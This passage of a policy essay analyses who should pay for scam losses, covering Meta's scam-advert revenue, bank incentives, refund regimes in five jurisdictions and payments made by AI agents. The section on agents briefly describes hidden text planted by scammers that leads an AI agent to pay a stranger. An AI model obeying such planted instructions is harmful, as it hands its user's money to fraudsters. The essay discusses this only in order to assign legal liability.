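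The second claim fits fraud better. If ten companies each hold one report of a new scam, the reports protect nobody. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a different setting, in which institutions run AI agents that can spread harm to one another. Each institution spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far the harm can reach.

### What Meta earns from scam adverts

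A platform that sells advertising has a further problem, because scammers buy its ads. In November 2025, Reuters published an investigation based on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the investigation and its follow-up articles.

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Another document estimated yearly revenue from adverts with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion. Scammers probably wouldn't keep paying that much unless they expected to take more from their victims, although some may pay with stolen cards.

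Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. If banning and doing nothing were the only options, that threshold would make sense only if losing an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as keeping a scammer. But Meta could also charge suspected scammers more. This raises scammers' costs and should deter the least profitable scams, but Meta collects more from the scammers who stay.

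A February 2025 document barred the team vetting advertisers from actions that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, or about $135 million over six months. The limit included revenue lost from honest adverts blocked by mistake.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He said the 10 per cent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate adverts, but did not give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. In tests, charging suspected scammers more had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue.

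Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have blocked more. A special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19 to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

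Meta also estimated in the documents that checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8 per cent of revenue, which on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion is about $7.9 billion a year. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, so a company that considered only its own profits would pay the fines. But Meta also calculated that European and British rules making it liable for users' losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion, and liability on that scale would make the checks the more profitable choice.

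Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta began verifying advertisers there after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its local profits. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it. But the advertising system then showed the blocked adverts more often in other countries, and Meta's staff noted that the harm moved with them. Taiwan's rule thus had both effects in Bono's argument, protecting people in Taiwan and pushing some of the scams onto people elsewhere.

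Governments have since put more pressure on the company. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first American state to sue Meta over scam adverts, according to the state's Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). In a separate case, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

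On 3 December, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam adverts. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests that Meta verify advertisers and exchange warnings with banks. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. That is as much as Meta's highest estimate of the first-year cost of verification.

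### Banks and telecom companies

Banks don't sell anything to scammers in this way, but their incentives differ between the two kinds of fraud. Suppose a bank employee could question a customer about a $49,500 transfer for ten minutes, at a cost of $7. If one such transfer in 1,000 is a scam and the call stops half of those, each call saves customers about $25 on average. A bank that must refund the customer will make the call. An American bank that owes nothing for authorised fraud preserves only some goodwill by calling, and it risks annoying the 999 customers who had a good reason to pay.

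Inconveniencing customers can cost a bank more than fraud does. In 2009, Herley estimated that if one in ten of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, the calls would cost the bank $48 million. Phishing cost all American banks and their customers a combined $60 million or so a year. A bank facing such support costs would be wary of any security measure that confused its customers, even one that worked well.

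The bank that receives the money may be best placed to stop it, because it can see a new account filling up with payments from strangers. But the loss falls on another bank's customer. Stricter account checks would drive away some of the receiving bank's honest customers, and the benefit would go mostly to its competitors unless the law made it share the loss.

Telecom companies have even less at stake in each scam. A phone company loses nothing when it lets a scam call through and the victim pays, but it will get complaints if it blocks a hospital's call by mistake. Phone companies gain from blocking the calls that annoy everybody, because customers notice and may choose a network for it. Publicity was surely part of the appeal of Virgin Media O2's AI grandmother. Phone companies gain much less from telling a bank that a customer has been on the phone to a suspicious number for an hour,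 because the customer will probably never know where the warning came from.

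## Who should pay for scam losses and prevention

A refund moves the loss from the victim to somebody else, but the scammer still keeps the money. Refund rules therefore reduce scammers' profits only if whoever pays responds by preventing fraud.

### The least-cost avoider

Economists who study law argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, whom they call the least-cost avoider. That party then has a reason to pay for any safeguard that costs less than the losses it prevents.

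Suppose fake investment adverts on one platform reach 100,000 customers of one bank, and 1,000 of them lose £1,000 each per year, or £1 million in total. The platform could prevent 60 per cent of the losses by checking its advertisers, at a cost of £100,000. The bank could prevent half of the remaining losses by questioning suspicious payments, at a cost of £150,000. Customers could also prevent half if each spent an hour a year checking adverts, but at £20 an hour their time would be worth £2 million. The table shows what happens if each party minimises its own costs and ignores its reputation.

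| Who bears the losses | Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Nobody | £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Bank | Bank | £150,000 | £500,000 | £650,000 |
| Platform | Platform | £100,000 | £400,000 | £500,000 |
| Bank and platform, half each | Platform | £100,000 | £400,000 | £500,000 |
| Whichever firm skipped its measure | Both | £250,000 | £200,000 | £450,000 |

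An equal split achieves no more than charging the platform alone. Once the platform checks its advertisers, the bank's questions would prevent another £200,000 of losses at a cost of £150,000. But the bank would save only half of that £200,000, so it doesn't ask the questions. Under the last rule, a firm that skips its measure pays for all the remaining losses, which is enough to make both firms act.

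The last rule works only if a regulator knows which measures are worthwhile. If someone invents a better fraud detector, a firm that bears the losses has a reason to buy it, but a firm that already meets its duties does not. Firms could also reach the best result by agreement, because a bank that bore all the losses would gain by paying the platform £100,000 to check its advertisers. In practice, many banks would benefit from those checks, and each would prefer that another bank pay for them.

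### Whether refunds make people careless

The usual objection to full refunds is moral hazard, meaning people take less care to avoid a loss when someone else will pay for it. Dishonest customers could also invent scams and claim refunds. The Australian Banking Association's *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) calls for rules that keep encouraging customers to protect themselves and do not make Australia more attractive to scammers.

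Parltrack's *Activities of Claude GRUFFAT related to 2023/0210(COD)*, a record of amendments to the EU's new payment rules, warns in one passage that a systematic refund right "might also cause moral hazard". Another passage argues that payment firms are the least-cost avoiders because they have more means than consumers to stop criminals who impersonate bank staff.

Moral hazard is probably weaker for scams than for most insured risks. A victim who believes they are moving money to safety is not considering the chance of a refund. A refund also does not undo all the harm. In a British survey that Frontier Economics cites, 85 per cent of victims reported long-term effects. The prospect of a refund is more likely to influence someone who knows they are taking a risk, such as a person buying a cheap concert ticket from a stranger.

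An excess, a fixed amount that the victim must bear, targets those cases. With an excess of £100, the buyer of a £60 ticket bears the whole loss, while someone who loses £10,000 gets back 99 per cent. Carelessness would also have to be severe for refunds to do more harm than good. In the example, charging the bank instead of customers lowers the total cost from £1 million to £650,000, and carelessness would have to raise the remaining losses by 70 per cent to cancel out that gain.

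### How five legal systems divide the losses

| | Who pays the victim | For what | Limits and conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving payment firms, half each | Authorised fraud by domestic bank transfer | £85,000 per claim; optional excess of up to £100 | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore | A bank, payment firm or mobile operator that breached a duty | Phishing scams | No payout without a breach | In force since December 2024 |
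| Australia | A bank, telecom company or platform that breached a duty | Scams in general | Automatic compensation proposed below A$3,000 | Most duties start in March 2027 |
| EU | The victim's bank | Payments to someone posing as that bank | Full amount, except for customer fraud or gross negligence | Final vote due on 14 December |
| United States | The victim's bank | Unauthorised transfers | Customer bears up to $50 after a prompt report | In force; no general refund right for authorised fraud |

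Britain's rule replaced a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed the code returned 68 per cent of their customers' losses and other firms returned 17 per cent, according to Frontier Economics. The sending firm must now normally refund the victim within five business days and can claim half of the refund from the receiving firm. Before the rule, receiving firms generally paid nothing, although they hold the mule accounts.

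Customers must consider relevant warnings, report promptly and answer the firm's questions. A firm cannot reject a claim for lack of caution if a vulnerability made the scam harder for the customer to resist. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. The cap matters much less than these exclusions, since over 99 per cent of reimbursable claims are below it.

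Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework is closer to the last rule in the worked example. Its guidelines assign duties to banks, payment firms and mobile operators, and a company that breaches its duties is expected to pay the victim, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2024). An official quoted by the telecom regulator IMDA said this would encourage every party to be vigilant. Singapore later added a duty for financial firms to monitor accounts for fraud, according to Reed Smith. The framework covers only phishing, so it doesn't help someone who puts their savings into a fake investment.

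Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers more kinds of scam and also applies to digital platforms. The government designated the three industries it covers in May 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). Most duties start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework* by ASIC, the country's financial regulator. Companies that breach their duties will face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims will be able to sue for damages (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026).

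The Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) sets out draft duties for platforms to verify advertisers and check adverts before publishing them, and for banks to act on high-risk payments before the money leaves. Under fault-based rules, working out whether a bank, a telecom company or a platform failed can cost more than a small loss itself. The proposal to automatically compensate losses under A$3,000 addresses this problem. The Treasury also asks whether companies should be able to deduct an excess. By the end of 2027, companies should have to report scam intelligence to a government body that can pass it on, which would help make up for the lack of shared detection.

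The EU's rules are not yet law. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December. The rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, so refunds will start in autumn 2028 at the earliest (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

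The new right to a refund applies only when a scammer impersonates the victim's own bank, not when one poses as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. The victim must report the fraud to the police, and the bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. If the bank alleges that the customer was grossly negligent, it must first ask for the customer's account of events, and it must prove the allegation. To protect customers who are pressured into raising their own spending limits, the rules also impose a default four-hour delay on increases made online or by phone.

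Two other articles in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) could matter more. Article 83 requires the banks at both ends to monitor payments for fraud. If the sender's bank cannot show that both did so, it must refund the payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. This could also help victims of fake investments, because the article is not limited to bank impersonation. Under Article 78, a platform that knew about the illegal content that led to the payment and failed to remove it promptly must compensate the bank. A platform that never learns about a scam owes nothing, so banks and users will have a reason to report scams, but platforms will have little reason to look for them.

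European customers already have a strong right to a refund for unauthorised fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish woman who entered her bank details on a fake page and lost about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. In October 2026, the court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately, but can then seek the money back if it proves the customer was grossly negligent.

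American refunds are much less reliable. Satyam and colleagues cite a 2024 Senate investigation of Zelle, an instant payment network owned by large American banks. In 2023, its three largest owner banks reimbursed victims of authorised fraud 12 per cent of the time. They reimbursed victims of unauthorised fraud 38 per cent of the time, down from 62 per cent in 2019, even though Regulation E generally requires refunds for unauthorised transfers. The bank that would have to pay also decides who qualifies, which weakens the right to a refund. The banks may have decided that many of these customers had authorised the payments.

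### What happened in Britain

The best evidence on how a refund rule affects fraud comes from Britain. Frontier Economics compared the year after the rule began with the period before it. The last two rows of the table compare 2023 with 2025 and cover payments outside the rule.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised fraud per £1 million sent by Faster Payments | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
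| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses through international payments | £21 million | £60 million |
| Yearly losses through cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher refund rate of 88 per cent, or £316 million, over the first 18 months. This rate excludes claims that the rule does not cover, while Frontier's 65 per cent includes many of them. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that period, and firms judged about 301,500 of them reimbursable. The refund a victim gets still depends heavily on their bank. Individual firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of all authorised losses, though differences in record-keeping explain part of that gap.

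The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their fraud rate by between 52 and 94 per cent, compared with at most 23 per cent for the five that had received the least. Firms' total spending on refunds did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

These results also allow a rough estimate of R, the fall in scammers' profit divided by the cost of the defence. Frontier estimates that yearly losses fell by £73 million and that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. If scammers' profit fell by as much as losses did, R was between 1.3 and 1.7.

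Frontier also makes a less certain estimate, which adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracts £39 million in case the rule caused all of the growth in international scams. This lowers R to between 0.9 and 1.2. Both ranges assume that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule. If AI would have pushed fraud higher, the rule prevented more of it than these ranges reflect.

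Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges had been growing since spring 2023, well before the rule began, so displacement probably explains only part of that increase. Losses through international payments had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, so displacement is a more plausible explanation for their increase.

There is little sign that customers became careless, but the evidence is weak. Firms rejected only about 3 per cent of claims for lack of caution, but one firm rejected over a quarter of its claims on this ground and others rejected none, so the rate depends partly on how firms apply the standard. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule. People who don't know they are insured cannot become careless because of it, so moral hazard could still grow as more people learn about the rule. Firms confirmed false claims in 0.5 per cent of cases by value,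 though a few suspected more than they could prove.

The rule also leaves out companies that could stop scams earlier. In Britain, 30 per cent of fraud by value and 69 per cent of cases start on online platforms. Another 31 per cent by value and 12 per cent of cases start with phone calls or texts. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) plans to consult in December 2026 on collecting yearly data about the platforms scammers use and on clearer guidance about customer caution. It expects to decide in May 2027.

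### How assistants change the calculation

Assistants make it easier for customers to protect themselves, which strengthens the case for leaving customers with some of the losses. In the worked example, each customer spent an hour a year on checking, valued at £20. An assistant that halved the losses would be worth £5 per customer if the bank and the platform did nothing, but only £1 if both had already acted. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, just reading the false alarms would take about £4 worth of time a year, so the assistant would be worth having only if the firms did nothing. At 0.1 per cent, it would be worth having in both cases, as long as it cost almost nothing to run.

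A bank that has to refund scam victims might pay for its customers' assistants. British firms refunded £249.6 million in the year to March 2026, or about £4.50 for each of some 55 million adults. Preventing half of that would save about £2.25 per adult, but the customer's own bank would save only a little over £1 a year because the receiving firm pays half of each refund. That might cover helping customers switch on a free phone feature, but not a $240 subscription. A bank could afford the subscription for the few customers who would each cost it £500 a year in refunds.

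If banks required customers to use an assistant to have an account, they would shut out people without a suitable phone. None of the five regimes provides for such a requirement. A bank could more easily defend requiring an assistant for extra cover. Some British firms already choose to refund losses above the £85,000 cap, and they could offer these refunds to customers who keep scam protection switched on.

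Refusing refunds to customers who ignored their assistant's warnings could backfire. Suppose a customer would lose £100 a year to scams on average and get £65 of it back, leaving a loss of £35. With an assistant that warns about every scam, the customer heeds half of the warnings, and the scam losses fall to £50. All of those remaining losses follow an ignored warning, so if the bank refuses such claims, the customer bears the whole £50. The customer is then £15 a year worse off with the assistant, even though it halved the fraud, and would do better to switch it off.

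Ignoring a warning is also reasonable when most warnings are false alarms. A fairer rule would count an ignored warning against a customer's claim only if the warning was specific, appeared at the moment of payment, and came from a system with a published false-alarm rate. If the phone also sends its warning to the bank, as Apple's new feature can, the bank can hold the payment itself and has a weaker excuse for refusing the claim.

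### When an agent pays a scammer

Liability under payment law depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, which can be hard to determine when an AI agent makes it. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month without approving any particular purchase. It suggests that regulators may split authorisation into stages, starting with what the user allowed the agent to do.

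There is no settled rule yet on liability for payments made by AI agents. In Britain, HM Treasury opened its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) in July. According to Linklaters, the Treasury is asking how the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments should change for agents. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the British government regards uncertainty about liability as a barrier to adopting AI in finance. Osborne Clarke expects disputes in Europe to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. An approval screen that records all three would help settle such cases.

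The answer should probably depend on how the scam worked:

| What happened | Closest legal category | Who could have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text made the agent pay a stranger | Unauthorised | The company that runs the agent |
| The agent bought from a fake shop within its budget | Unclear | The company that runs the agent, or the firm that accepted the shop as a merchant |
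| A deceived user told the agent to pay | Authorised | The bank or the agent, by delaying the payment |

The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* supports the first classification, because the new EU rules will treat a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes as unauthorised and make the payment firm liable. American law may support the opposite one, because Regulation E does not protect transfers by someone to whom the customer gave access to the account, unless the customer has told the bank to stop them. If courts applied that exception to agents, a customer whose agent obeyed a scammer might have no right to a refund.

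Freshfields (2026) suggests that, without guidance, Britain's approach to authorised fraud might indicate how regulators would treat agents. Under that approach, the two payment firms would share the loss and the AI company would pay nothing. This would be a poor result when a scammer plants instructions for the agent, because a bank cannot see them. The bank could instead refund the customer, who would not have to sue a technology company, and then recover the money from the AI company if its agent caused the payment. The EU text already lets banks recover losses from other payment firms and intermediaries, but an AI company may be neither.

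This liability would change how companies design agents. In the earlier calculation, an agent that paid without asking lost $287 of its user's money to scammers each year. A company that earned $240 a year from the subscription could not afford to cover that loss. An approval step that stopped nine in ten thefts would reduce what the company owed to about $29, so the company would have a strong reason to add one.

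### Public money, levies, duties and insurance

Liability deals with losses that someone can trace to a particular failure. Governments could also support prevention directly.

The best argument for publicly funded assistants is that they would reach people who can't afford one and would also benefit people other than the user. But giving every American adult a $240 assistant would cost $64 billion a year, about four times the losses people reported to the FTC in 2025. Adding scam protection to products people already have, at $5 a head, would cost $1.3 billion and would be worthwhile if it prevented about 8 per cent of reported losses. Even then, the government might pay for protection that Google and Apple already provide free. Many people would also distrust a state-funded assistant that read their messages, so vouchers for a provider of the user's choice would be better than a government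 product. Goldstein and Moschetta favour regulation and targeted incentives to build protection into email, browsers and messaging services, which would spare people the choice.

A levy could make platforms pay for the harm their adverts and accounts help to cause. A levy on revenue would raise money but give platforms no reason to remove scams, whereas a levy on each pound lost would make every scam cost them money. Frontier puts British consumers' domestic authorised losses at about £350 million a year. If 30 per cent of those losses start on platforms, a levy equal to that share would raise about £105 million a year.

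It is hard to decide where a scam started, because a victim may see an advert on one platform, talk to the scammer on another and pay after a phone call. A platform that made reporting easy could also end up paying more than one that hid its report button. Platforms might also avoid the levy by turning away new advertisers, most of whom are honest. Australia's consultation raises a similar concern about how advert checks would affect small businesses.

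An advantage of placing duties on AI companies is that they can correct a model for all its users at once, and only they can examine why their agents made a payment. The duties would have to be narrow, because a company that owed $1,000 for every scam its assistant missed and nothing for false alarms would flag almost every message or remove the feature. Requiring the company to pay for thefts its own agent carries out and to publish its detection and false-alarm rates would avoid this problem. No such duty would stop scammers from running free models on their own computers.

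Insurance is best suited to rare, large losses. Someone with a one-in-100 chance of losing $6,000 could replace that risk with a premium of $60 plus the insurer's costs. But people at high risk have the most reason to buy it. Suppose 90 people in 100 each expect to lose $10 a year and the other ten each expect to lose $510. The average is $60, but if the insurer charges that and the 90 drop out, it must raise the premium to $510. Britain avoids this because its system is in effect compulsory insurance. Every account comes with the right to a refund, and all customers share the cost through what banks charge or pay them.

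Private insurers could also encourage people to use assistants by charging lower premiums to those who do. If an assistant halved losses, an insurer could take $255 a year off the premium of a customer whose expected annual loss is $510, enough to pay for a $240 subscription. The average customer would get only $30 off. To offer either discount, the insurer would have to check that the assistant was switched on, though it would not need to see the customer's messages.
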